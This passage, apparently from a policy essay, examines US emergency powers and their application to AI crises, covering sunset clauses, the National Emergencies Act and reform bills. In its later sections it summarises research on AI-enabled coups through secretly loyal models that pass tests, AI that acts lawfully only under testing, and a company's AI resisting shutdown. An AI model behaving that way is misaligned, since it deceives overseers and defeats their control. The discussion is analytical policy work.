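Their more troubling objection is to reassurance itself. People may be frightened because they are in danger, and a government that calms them removes the pressure to deal with the cause. Ackerman replies that after a huge attack nobody can estimate the risk, so public fear is a poor guide to what the government should do. He is probably right about the first weeks. But during a long AI pause, a reassured public might stop demanding the safety research that would allow training to resume.

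### If the danger grows

The escalator assumes that the need for emergency measures shrinks as the thresholds rise. This is reasonable after a terrorist attack, when the police gradually find the conspirators and fear subsides. But the danger from AI might grow. A pause would then need 51 votes to begin, when the danger was smallest, and 80 to continue six months later, when it was greater.

Support might keep up with the rising thresholds if it grew with the danger, but a successful pause prevents the incidents that would persuade doubtful members to keep voting for it. After six months without an incident, supporters would say the pause was working, and opponents would say it had never been necessary.

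A defender of the escalator can reply that a measure that must last for years should not rest on emergency power. The 69 members who still want a pause when the third vote fails can pass an ordinary law. That law would stay in force after support had fallen to 45, because ending it would take another law, so it would protect the public for longer than emergency extensions by simple majority. Members could also hold proper hearings, define which training runs the pause covers, and set out what a developer must prove before resuming.

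Ackerman might dislike this answer, since he wanted to stop temporary restrictions from becoming permanent, though he was thinking mainly of people imprisoned without ordinary proof of guilt. Democracies regulate drugs and nuclear power indefinitely without giving up their freedoms, and a permanent rule about AI training could be similar. But an official's emergency power to decide which companies to stop, and on what terms, ought to lapse.

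The reply depends heavily on whether the president signs the bill. If he does, a simple majority is enough to pass it, although the Senate would normally need 60 votes to end debate. If he vetoes it, an override would take 67 votes in the 100-member chamber. The 69 supporters at the four-month vote would be enough, but with support falling by about four a month, they would drop below 67 roughly two weeks later. Supporters would therefore have to start on the ordinary law soon after the emergency began, and even then some of them might refuse to override a president of their own party.

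A president who asked for the emergency might still veto the law, because it would replace his broad discretion with detailed limits. He could hold out for a looser bill while the emergency ran out, leaving members of Congress to choose between his terms and no pause. A new president might oppose the pause, and could also veto any further extension that Congress passed as a law.

By the six-month point in the example, the pause would have 61 votes but would need 80 as an emergency measure, or 67 as an ordinary law passed over a veto.

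## Do expiry dates stop temporary powers from becoming permanent?

Ackerman's rising thresholds work only because each extension expires after two months, so keeping the powers requires another vote. They rely on a simpler device, the sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it. Sunset clauses also make it easier to pass a law in a crisis, because legislators who dislike a bill can reassure themselves that it will lapse in a few years.

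Congress can put an expiry date on a particular use of a power or on the power itself. If the date applies only to the use, an order against one AI model might lapse after 30 days while the statute behind it stays in force. If the date applies to the power, the statute lapses and nobody can issue new orders under it. Most of the Defense Production Act will lapse this way if Congress does not extend it.

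Four details decide how strong a sunset clause is:

- **Who renews.** An official who can renew his own power will usually find a reason to do so. A legislature has less to gain from renewal.
- **How often.** A short period forces an early second look. If it is too short, the votes become a routine that nobody prepares for.
- **On what evidence.** If the law asks for nothing new, last year's reasons will do again.
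- **How much at once.** When a single vote covers a whole package, legislators may renew a bad power to keep a useful one.

The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that expiry dates suit newly discovered risks, because legislators can act on the little they know and decide again when they know more. This argument applies well to AI, provided that someone studies the risks before the law expires.

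### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

Congress wanted yearly expiry in the National Emergencies Act of 1976 because it had seen what happened without it. President Truman declared an emergency over the Korean War in 1950, and his successors used the same declaration to get powers for the Vietnam War, according to Little (2025), in *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?* The Act works as follows:

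1. **Declaration.** The president proclaims an emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it.
2. **Choice of powers.** He names the statutes he intends to use. A declaration opens up about 150 powers, by the Brennan Center's count.
3. **Renewal.** The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue. He needs no vote and no new evidence.
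4. **Termination.** The president can end the emergency whenever he likes. Congress can end it by joint resolution, which he can veto.

The Act also tells each House to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. Congress mostly ignored this duty.

Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has needed a two-thirds vote in each house to end an emergency against the president's wishes. A president with the support of 34 senators can therefore continue the emergency even if every other member of Congress votes to end it.

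Congress tested this in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency to build more of a border wall than Congress had agreed to pay for. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, describes his declaration as the first under the Act whose express purpose was to get around Congress. The Senate voted 59–41 to end it, with twelve Republicans in favour, and the House agreed. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds needed.

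The House majority can also avoid such votes by suspending the Act's fast track for resolutions to end an emergency. The fast track's deadlines are measured in calendar days. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule under which no day for the rest of that year's session counted as a calendar day for resolutions against the emergencies behind Trump's first new tariffs.

### Emergencies that outlast their cause

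The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. At least 47 were still in force on that date, and the status of several others is unclear. The number in force has risen quickly. The Congressional Research Service counted 30 on 1 February 2019 (Aftergood 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*), and there were around 40 when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

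Congress ended just one of the 91 emergencies, the one for COVID-19. President Biden signed that resolution in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

President Carter declared the oldest emergency still in force on 14 November 1979, over the Iranian hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Little that presidents keep renewing the emergency because they still want the sanctions that began with it. Many people who think the hostage crisis is over would also keep the sanctions, but Congress could put them in an ordinary law. If the sanctions stay under a declaration of emergency, later presidents inherit its powers and can use them for other purposes. Biden's AI order drew on Obama's 2015 emergency in this way, and Trump renewed that emergency in March 2026.

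Other renewals are harder to defend. Trump declared an emergency over trade deficits in order to impose tariffs. He continued it on 24 March 2026, a month after the Supreme Court ruled that it could not support those tariffs. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) points out that he had also extended his energy emergency in January without any additional explanation. The administration used that emergency to stop coal plants from retiring while blocking new wind farms, which is hard to reconcile with an energy shortage.

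The yearly expiry date sometimes ends an emergency. The Brennan Center list includes several that no president appears to have renewed, such as one over the 2009 swine flu and one from May 2020 over foreign equipment in the power grid. But these lapsed because the president had lost interest, and a president whose interest returns can declare a new emergency. Trump did so for the grid on 26 August 2026, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). Missing the deadline may not matter much. One of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of a late renewal notice, and the next notice continued it.

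A president can cancel the effect of a sunset clause by declaring an emergency, as happened with export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. Congress used to pass export control statutes with expiry dates and sometimes let them run out. Presidents then declared an emergency and kept the same regulations in force under IEEPA. The list contains six such declarations between 1983 and 2001. The last kept most of the export control system in force until Congress passed a new statute in 2018. That statute has no expiry date, but Trump still renewed the emergency in August 2025.

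Presidents are also declaring emergencies more often. Trump declared eleven between January 2025 and June 2026. Diamond counted executive orders and proclamations that mention an emergency and do not rely on IEEPA, and found that Trump issued about as many in one year as any recent predecessor did in four or eight years. The word search is crude because it counts trivial mentions and misses emergency powers that agencies use on their own. But Trump's pace was close to that of the first months of the pandemic, even though there was no comparable crisis.

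### The ARTICLE ONE Act

The leading proposal for reform is the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced it on 20 August. Two earlier versions won committee approval but did not become law. A Senate committee approved one by 12 votes to 2 in July 2019, according to POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*, and a House committee approved the other in September 2024.

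The bill would reverse the default, so that an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Congress would also have to approve each yearly renewal. Members could approve some of the powers the president had asked for and reject others. If Congress did not approve an emergency, the president could not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of his term. A House majority could not protect an emergency by manipulating the calendar to prevent a vote, because without a vote the emergency would end.

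One clause could help a government when Congress cannot meet to restrain it. If Congress is physically unable to meet, the 30 days begin only when it next convenes. The bill sets no limit on this delay and does not require a court to check whether Congress really could not meet.

The bill also exempts emergencies in which the president uses only IEEPA, which is a larger gap. The Brennan Center marks only seven of the 91 declarations it lists as not involving that statute. In the Office of Rep. Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), Cohen said that an emergency from the Carter administration should not still be in effect. But that emergency, which concerns Iran, rests on IEEPA, so his bill would probably leave it under the old rules.

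The bill would do little about AI for the same reason. It would not cover an IEEPA order against a foreign model. It also would not cover export controls or the present Defense Production Act, because neither requires a declaration. It would clearly restrain only one of the four main powers a president might use against an AI system, the old power over radio stations.

The bill will die with the current session unless Congress passes it by 3 January. Diamond thinks Trump would almost certainly veto any such reform. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority to change the law that created the problem, just as it does to end an emergency over a president's veto.

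### What became of the PATRIOT Act's expiry dates

The USA PATRIOT Act is an example of a legislature renewing temporary powers. Congress passed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005.

In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of the Patriot Act's sixteen expiring provisions permanent and set new expiry dates for the other two. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records with an order from a secret court. Congress extended both in 2010 and twice more in 2011.

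In 2006, members of Congress who doubted the Patriot Act used its expiry deadline to bargain for safeguards, including an audit by the Justice Department's inspector general. The inspector general reported in 2007 that the FBI had widely misused national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. The power to issue these letters had never had an expiry date, so without the audit requirement nobody would have had to re-examine it.

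The votes of 2010 and 2011 were much less useful, because many members did not know what they were renewing. The government was secretly using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. It had prepared a classified paper on the programme for members before the 2011 votes, but the House intelligence committee did not give it to all of them. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the programme's existence in June 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 did not allow it. The next deadline fell three weeks later. Congress let the provisions lapse for a day and then renewed them without the bulk collection.

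Both provisions lapsed again on 15 March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on terms. Congress did not revive them when it renewed a related surveillance law in 2024. An exception still lets investigators use them in cases that began before the lapse.

Fourteen of the sixteen temporary powers became permanent at the first serious deadline, and the other two lasted more than fourteen years beyond it. The deadlines were most useful when an audit or a leak had given legislators new information. Without it, they renewed the powers. Secret evidence would also be a problem under an AI law, so the law should give legislators a right to see the test results before they vote.

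Britain's experience similarly shows that renewing emergency powers can become a habit even when the legislature must vote on it. In 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed an anti-terrorism law that was to last six months. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it for a quarter of a century and then replaced it with a permanent law.

### Limits on governors after 2020

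American states tightened their own emergency rules during the pandemic. Pennsylvania's governor used to be able to declare an emergency for 90 days and renew it without limit. In June 2020 the legislature voted to end the COVID-19 emergency, but the state's highest court held that the governor could veto the resolution, reasoning much as the U.S. Supreme Court had in *Chadha*. Voters then amended the state constitution, a kind of change Congress cannot make by statute. Since May 2021 an emergency in Pennsylvania has lasted at most 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and a simple majority of the legislature can end one without facing a veto.

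As a result, legislators ended the COVID-19 emergency within weeks. In August 2021 they also declined to extend an emergency over opioid addiction, which the governor had been renewing every 90 days since January 2018. Addiction was still a problem, but it was no longer a sudden event that left the legislature no time to act.

Other states chose different limits. Kentucky set a 30-day limit on most of a governor's emergency orders. Ohio set a 90-day limit, and its legislature can end an emergency after the first 30 days.

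In 2020 Michigan's governor got round such a limit for several months. A 1976 state law required the legislature's approval to extend an emergency beyond 28 days. When legislators refused to extend the COVID-19 emergency in April, Governor Gretchen Whitmer ended it and declared a new one the same day. She also relied on a 1945 law with no time limit. In October the state's supreme court ruled that she could not avoid the 28-day limit by redeclaring the emergency, and it struck down the 1945 law. Within days the state health department reissued many of the same rules under a public health statute.

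These limits matter for AI because a governor might act before a president does. The Cato Institute notes that many state laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let the governor commandeer private property or suspend regulations. It complains that the pandemic reforms were needlessly partisan because legislators wrote them after governors had already used the powers. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, still sets no fixed end date for a state of emergency, and its COVID-19 emergency lasted almost three years.

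### Evidence from other countries

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency than at other times. This increase is relative, so if four in a hundred democracies would start to decline in an ordinary year (a hypothetical number), seven in a hundred would in an emergency year.

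The study can't show whether the emergency caused the decline. A war or an uprising may prompt a state of emergency and also damage a democracy directly. A leader who already intends to dismantle democracy also has a reason to declare an emergency. Researchers can adjust for a war, but they have no good measure of a leader's intentions.

Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt avoid part of this difficulty by studying natural disasters, because politicians can't choose when those happen. In *Emergencies* (2022), they report that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and they compare deaths from disasters of similar severity in countries with different provisions. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, which Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters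 as a pretext to gain power.

However, constitutions are not randomly assigned, so other differences between countries could explain the result. A state with a weak civil service, for example, might both give its president sweeping powers and rescue fewer people after a disaster. The study is better evidence against the common assumption that wider powers save lives than for the claim that they cause deaths.

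*The Bound Executive*, the pandemic study by Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, covered more than 100 countries. It is descriptive, so it cannot show that a court or legislature changed the course of the epidemic, or that a particular clause led a court to act boldly. But it has enough counterexamples to refute the claim that executives inevitably escape control in a crisis.

All three studies measure states of emergency, constitutional powers and checks in general, so they don't show what effect expiry dates have. To isolate that effect, a researcher would need to compare similar powers with and without a sunset clause, excluding cases where legislators added the clause because they already distrusted the government. American states might allow something close to this comparison, since their time limits differ but they have much else in common.

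### Is there a ratchet?

Sunset clauses respond to the fear of a ratchet, in which executive power grows in each crisis and does not fully fall back afterwards. The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known version of this argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that in a crisis the public demands action, and the government prefers commands to taxes because the cost of commands is harder to see. When the crisis ends, officials and the groups that benefited defend the new programmes, and most people have grown used to them. The government shrinks, but it stays larger than it would have been without the crisis.

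Federal spending in the Second World War fits this pattern. It rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% in 1948. The fall suggests that much crisis government does end. But Higgs cared more about what the government had authority to do than about how much it spent. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and employers still do this.

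Posner and Vermeule doubt that there is a general ratchet. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they object that supporters of the idea rarely explain why a society that has accepted a restriction could not later drop it. American civil liberties have grown stronger over the past century despite several wars. The government jailed critics of the First World War, but the courts later developed some of the world's strongest protections for speech. If every crisis permanently removed some freedom, there should be little left. They add that a measure may survive because it turned out to be useful.

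The two sides are partly talking about different powers. Posner and Vermeule's best examples are about speech and detention, where victims and judges pushed back. Higgs's are about the economy, where many people each bear a small cost and few protest. An AI emergency power would mostly be a power over companies, so Higgs's evidence seems more relevant. But AI companies are richer and better organised than most of the people who pay for an economic programme, and they would fight a restriction that cost them money, though perhaps less hard if it hurt their smaller rivals more than it hurt them.

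Posner and Vermeule are right that a temporary measure's survival proves nothing by itself. Automatic tax deductions, for example, may have survived because they work. The important question is whether anybody examined a power and chose to keep it. Under the National Emergencies Act, we can't tell, because a president can renew an emergency without examining anything.

### A renewal calendar for a dangerous model

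Suppose that, in the dangerous-release case, the government restricts a model on 1 March after testers find ten ways to make it help attack hospital networks. The table uses invented events to compare yearly renewal by the president with renewal by Congress every 30 days, based on new technical evidence.

| Date | What happens | Yearly renewal by the president | 30-day renewal by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
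| 1 March | The government restricts the model. | The order runs for a year. | The order runs to 31 March. |
| 20 March | The developer submits a fix. | Officials test it when they choose. | Independent testers start at once, because Congress needs their report. |
| 31 March | The fix stops seven of the ten attacks. | No decision is due. | Both Houses read the report and renew to 30 April. |
| 25 April | A second fix stops all ten. | Officials may lift the order, or hold out for promises. | The testers send a new report. |
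| 30 April | The model is back to an ordinary level of risk. | The order continues. | The order's supporters can't find a majority, and it lapses. |
| 1 March, next year | Rivals now sell stronger models. | The president renews by notice, or lets the order lapse. | – |

The order lasts 60 days under one calendar and could last a year or more under the other. Officials might lift it early. Commerce ended its June order after eighteen days, before a decision was due under either calendar.

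Even so, a 30-day limit might have changed the negotiations. If the order had been due to lapse on 12 July, Anthropic could have refused the demands it thought unreasonable and waited. Commerce would have had to consider whether its evidence would persuade Congress. A deadline can restrain officials this way even if Congress never votes.

*Chadha* does not prevent this arrangement, because Congress would renew the power by joint resolution, and a president who wanted to keep the power would sign the resolution. A president who no longer wanted the power could lift the order anyway.

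The evidence would need its own rules, because otherwise Congress might rely on the first report at every monthly vote. The tests should be run after the last vote, by testers independent of both the developer and the agency that issued the order. They should also compare the model with others that anyone can already get. If a free model gives the same help with attacks, restricting this one protects nobody, however dangerous it is. The Cato Institute also wants a new vote and new evidence for each renewal of an AI emergency.

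Monthly votes have drawbacks. Congress usually leaves Washington for most of August, so a necessary restriction could lapse then unless the law required members to return. A developer might also put off an expensive fix in the hope that Congress would vote against renewal, though it would lose another month of sales if the restriction were renewed. And if the danger lasted a year, members would vote on it about a dozen times and might stop reading the reports, as British legislators probably did with their terrorism law. After perhaps three renewals, Congress should have to pass an ordinary law or let the restriction end.

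The long-pause case needs less frequent votes. Little would change in a month, so monthly votes on whether to resume training would mostly reflect the mood in Congress. An ordinary law that expired after two or three years would give researchers time to make new findings.

Officials must not be able to extend emergency powers past their expiry date by declaring the same emergency again, as Governor Whitmer tried to do in Michigan. The ARTICLE ONE Act's ban on a second declaration over the same circumstances would be too broad for an AI crisis, because a model that passed its tests in April might prove dangerous in some other way in June. A better rule would allow a new order only if the government could identify a danger that Congress had not already considered.

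The expiry date should also cover whatever the government obtained while the order was in effect. An expiry date on the June order alone would have left Anthropic's promises about future models in force. Congress can pass a law requiring every developer to give official testers early access. Unless it does, a promise that one company made to get its products back should lapse with the order.

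## Could AI weaken the checks that emergency law relies on?

An expiry date works only if the soldiers, officials and companies carrying out an emergency order stop when it lapses. Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of them refuse, delay or talk to the press. If AI systems did their work, a leader could much more easily ignore deadlines and voting rules without repealing them.

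South Korea provides a recent example of this check. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which has the power to end it. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out of the chamber, and that he had not. Less than three hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to lift martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, attributed the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

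But this check often fails. In 1942 American soldiers and officials began moving about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps, and very few refused to take part. People probably find it easier to resist a sudden, plainly illegal order than one backed by law and a frightened public.

### The unitary artificial executive

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that practical difficulties have limited American presidents more than the Constitution has. He describes five ways AI could remove those difficulties and thinks existing legal doctrine allows all five.

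Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI attack on the power grid. Within hours, the president invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Defense Production Act and his constitutional authority, and AI systems start monitoring network traffic and screening payments. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. The president's AI might also decide what counts as the next emergency. Rozenshtein relies on the courts' habit of deferring to presidents on national security, from the *Prize Cases* to the 2018 ruling that upheld Trump's travel ban.

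He overstates that habit. One of his examples was the use of IEEPA for tariffs, which the Supreme Court ended four months later. He also says that emergencies used to end, which limited them, yet he counts more than 40 still in force, so permanent emergencies don't require AI. AI might change the cost of keeping a surveillance system running after the crisis is over.

**Perfect enforcement.** Officials lack the resources to pursue every breach of the law, so the Supreme Court, in *Heckler v. Chaney* and similar cases, has largely let them choose which to pursue. AI could let them detect far more breaches with the same resources. Rozenshtein gives the example of a system that finds every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each one. Under the Constitution, the president must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and a president could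 argue that this duty permits or even requires total enforcement. Punishment would then become harsher than Congress intended, because legislators set penalties assuming that officials would overlook minor cases.

Detection is only part of enforcement, however. Deporting someone, for example, still takes officers and often a judge. Perfect enforcement is most plausible when the penalty is also digital, such as freezing a bank account or cutting off access to a cloud service. Orders in an AI emergency would often be enforced this way.

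**Information dominance.** Under the government speech doctrine, the First Amendment does not restrict what the government itself says. The Court developed the doctrine in cases about things like park monuments and number plate slogans. Rozenshtein points out that it sets no limit on volume, so a president could send every citizen a different AI-written message about the same scandal. In his scenario, a parent in Ohio who worries about safety receives fake local crime statistics, a neighbour who cares about civil liberties reads about a partisan witch hunt, and officials persuade social media companies to make news of congressional hearings harder to find. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) offers some protection against that last step because it held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech, but it is often hard to prove that persuasion became coercion. If Posner and Vermeule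 are right that public opinion restrains presidents more than law does, this mechanism is especially worrying because it lets a president manipulate public opinion.

The law professor Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for an AI system whose reasoning nobody can explain, used in national security work that is itself secret. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from courts, which usually defer to military judgements. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a foreign AI probes the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. An American military AI detects it in 30 milliseconds and disables air defences and communications abroad within three minutes. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president learns of it at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it later from CNN.

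This scenario is better evidence that oversight could fail than that the president would gain power, because she had no part in the decision either. Whoever wrote the rules for the counterattack had more influence over it than she did.

**Control over the executive branch.** According to the unitary executive theory, all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view in cases such as *Seila Law*, partly because the president and vice president are the only officials elected by the whole nation. But no president can supervise the executive branch's nearly three million employees, and even a diligent one has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues.

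Rozenshtein thinks AI could make such supervision possible. He recounts that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. It later used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Meta could not object because anyone can download and run the model. A more ambitious administration could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and have it check every memo in every agency. The model would supply a presidential "opinion" on a wetlands permit the president had never heard of. Staff could keep it accurate by showing him a sample of its decisions.

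Sorting emails is much simpler than running the government. Many statutes assign a decision to a named official, and courts can strike down an agency's decision if it lacks adequate reasons. The people who train the model might also gain more power than the president, since he would see only a few of its answers. Still, the June order against Anthropic suggests that some emergency actions already face few obstacles, since the Commerce Department needed only a letter and the company's compliance.

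Rozenshtein does not welcome this. He asks whether bureaucratic friction is "a feature, not a bug", because expert dissent and slow procedure may protect the country from tyranny. Supporters of a strong presidency would answer that unelected officials also use friction to obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. Each side is right about some cases, but if friction were removed altogether, a president would no longer have to convince anyone that an order was lawful before it took effect.

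### How AI could help a small group seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine a more extreme possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize power have always needed supporters, and the paper describes three ways in which advanced AI could replace them:

- **Open loyalty:** a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
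- **Secret loyalty:** the leaders of an AI project build systems that pass security tests but serve those leaders once an army or government has installed them.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people have sole use of AI that is far better than any human at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design.

No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument assumes AI systems considerably more capable than those most governments now use. It describes what could happen but cannot establish how likely it is. An emergency could make open loyalty and exclusive access easier to achieve, since a government could cite the danger to justify installing AI quickly, skipping the tests and shutting down everyone else's models.

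### Designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders

If AI agents replace people who could have refused illegal orders, one response is to design agents that refuse them too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose agents that obey their users only within the law, refusing illegal orders and not using illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast these agents with an "AI henchman", which follows the law only when breaking it might get its user into trouble.

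They worry that an AI agent does not share the fear of prison and lawsuits that partly restrains human officials. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the statute applies only to a "person", the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune.

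O'Keefe and colleagues would bar AI agents from sensitive government jobs unless tests first showed that the agents reliably follow the law. They compare this with existing rules that generally keep convicted felons out of the FBI and the armed forces. They are sceptical of banning AI agents from government altogether, because officials may need trusted AI to monitor private companies' systems.

The difficulty in an emergency is deciding what is illegal. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach conclusions that no judge would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many questions about executive power never reach a court. It could accept the president's interpretation, which normally binds the executive branch, but then it would refuse nothing that his lawyers had approved. Commerce's claim in June that using a chatbot was an export shows how hard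 it could be to decide what is illegal, since no court has settled the question.

Giving judges the last word creates a different problem: if one district judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every government agent at once, that judge would have enormous power, and any mistake would affect every agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. That might work for a standing question of law, but in the runaway-agent case the dispute could be over before the panel met.

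O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, record further criticisms from a meeting of more than forty scholars. Someone would have to choose whether an agent reads a statute by its wording or its purpose, and that choice would apply on a vast scale. Agents that never broke a rule could also produce something like the perfect enforcement that Rozenshtein fears. Some participants worried that placing legal duties on AI agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them. But few disputed that the threat of a lawsuit would deter government AI less than it deters government employees.

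Developers also may not be able to build such an agent. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical constraints as well as the legal basis. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably follow any set of instructions, and an agent might behave lawfully in tests but not afterwards.

For emergency powers, Congress could ask for something narrower. An agent can check whether a named official has signed an order, whether the order has expired, and whether a court has suspended it or both Houses have approved it, all without a theory of constitutional law. If the order lapsed on day 14, the agent would stop that day. A court or another body outside the executive would have to control the records the agent checks, so that the president's staff couldn't change the date or fake the vote. Agents built this way could make an expiry date harder to ignore than it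 is now.

However, they would not replace the commander in Seoul. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the order that excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast. An agent that correctly predicted the Court's ruling would have helped enforce the order, while a person could still have refused on grounds of conscience. A law should therefore require a human to approve any order that detains people or uses force against them, and should protect officials who refuse such an order or report an abuse to Congress.

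### Switching a model off and taking it over

An AI emergency could also give the executive tools that would weaken these checks. A government facing a dangerous frontier model might order the developer to switch it off, or take it over and run it. Both can look like ways to control the model, but taking it over could leave the government with a powerful AI system after the emergency ends.

| | Switching the model off | Taking the model over |
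|---|---|---|
| What the government gains | Time to deal with the danger | A powerful system that it can use |
| What happens when the legal power lapses | The developer can restart the model | Officials may still have copies, and anything they made with it |
| How an outsider can tell it has ended | The model is available again | Someone must show that no copy remains |

Seizing an AI model would be harder to reverse than older seizures were. When President Truman returned the steel mills, everyone could see who was running them. A government that returned a model could keep a copy of the weights without the owner knowing. Officials could also keep a record of software flaws the model had found, or a smaller model they had trained on its answers. They could still have all of these after their legal right to use them expired.

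In February, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would have come close to a takeover. Anthropic would still have owned Claude, but the Pentagon would have had a version without the company's restrictions, and Anthropic could not have removed it from the Pentagon's systems when the order expired.

Even a power only to switch models off can leave the government with a monopoly. In the long-pause case, the government might stop private companies from training models while its own laboratories continued. After a year, it could have the most capable models in the country without having seized any.

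A statute for AI emergencies would therefore need at least these rules:

- **No use of the model.** An order to stop a model gives officials no right to run it, copy its weights or train another system on its answers. The statute should say that no other emergency law gives them that right either.
- **The same limits for the government.** A halt to training or use covers government models of similar ability, including those that contractors run.
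- **Help without possession.** If defenders need a frontier model to trace rogue agents, a developer runs it for them, for tasks that the order lists. Those tasks cannot include policing the public or sending it political messages.
- **Removal at the end.** If officials have obtained any copies despite these rules, they must delete them, along with any systems derived from them, and let inspectors from outside the executive check. A court keeps whatever it needs as evidence.
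- **A full record.** Every use of AI to carry out the order leaves a log that the courts and Congress can obtain. DiNapoli (2026), responding to Rozenshtein's lecture, warned that an AI model centred on the Oval Office could reshape government records as well as decisions.

If Congress expressly banned takeovers, a president who seized a model anyway would have a weaker case in court, because the seizure would fall into the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power. Deleting the model is a much weaker safeguard, because even after inspectors confirm that a known copy is gone, they cannot prove that nobody made another.

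Some emergencies might require officials to take physical custody of the model's weights, for instance if thieves were about to steal them or the developer refused to secure them. Storing the weights offline under a court's supervision would still prevent anyone from running the model. An attack that only the seized model could stop is a harder case. Congress could allow the model's use by a separate vote, but it should recognise that it may be granting the capability permanently.

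### The case for giving overseers AI, and the danger from companies

AI could also strengthen the checks on a president. A judge reviewing an order to disconnect ten thousand machines could use AI to find those that showed no sign of infection, and congressional staff could use it to search millions of log entries before a vote. Rozenshtein wants Congress to rebuild its technical expertise, including the Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995. He also wants courts to have access to their own AI experts.

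These tools would help only if overseers could get the evidence. OpenAI decided which dates the METR and Redwood investigators could examine, and reading the evidence faster would not have changed that. Overseers would also need to get their model from a different supplier than the executive does, because otherwise the same hidden flaw or secret loyalty could mislead both.

Keeping frontier models away from the executive also has a drawback, because it leaves them in the hands of a few companies. Voters cannot remove a company's CEO, and a developer is especially well placed to build secret loyalties into its models. Davidson et al. recommend auditing models for such loyalties, giving several groups access to the most capable systems, and having governments buy from more than one independent supplier. Competition among suppliers also makes it harder for one company to exploit a government's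 dependence on it, but it lets a government whose request is refused go to a less scrupulous firm.

The power of AI companies is a good reason for the government to inspect them and to have strong authority to shut down their models. It is a much weaker reason for a takeover, because a president who seized a dangerous company's model would control both the model and the army. But if the company's AI resisted the shutdown, the government might need comparable AI to enforce it. It would be safer to arrange access in advance from several rival developers, on terms set by Congress, than to let the president take whichever model he wanted during the crisis.

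## What would the AI bills and reform proposals of 2026 provide?

Congress has not set rules for stopping or taking over a frontier model, but in 2026 its members introduced three bills that would let the government halt work on the most advanced AI. Two would create emergency powers, one for the Department of Homeland Security and one for the Commerce Department. The third would use ordinary law to ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development. None was close to passing in early December, and all three will expire with the current Congress on 3 January unless both Houses pass them first.

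### The AI Kill Switch Act

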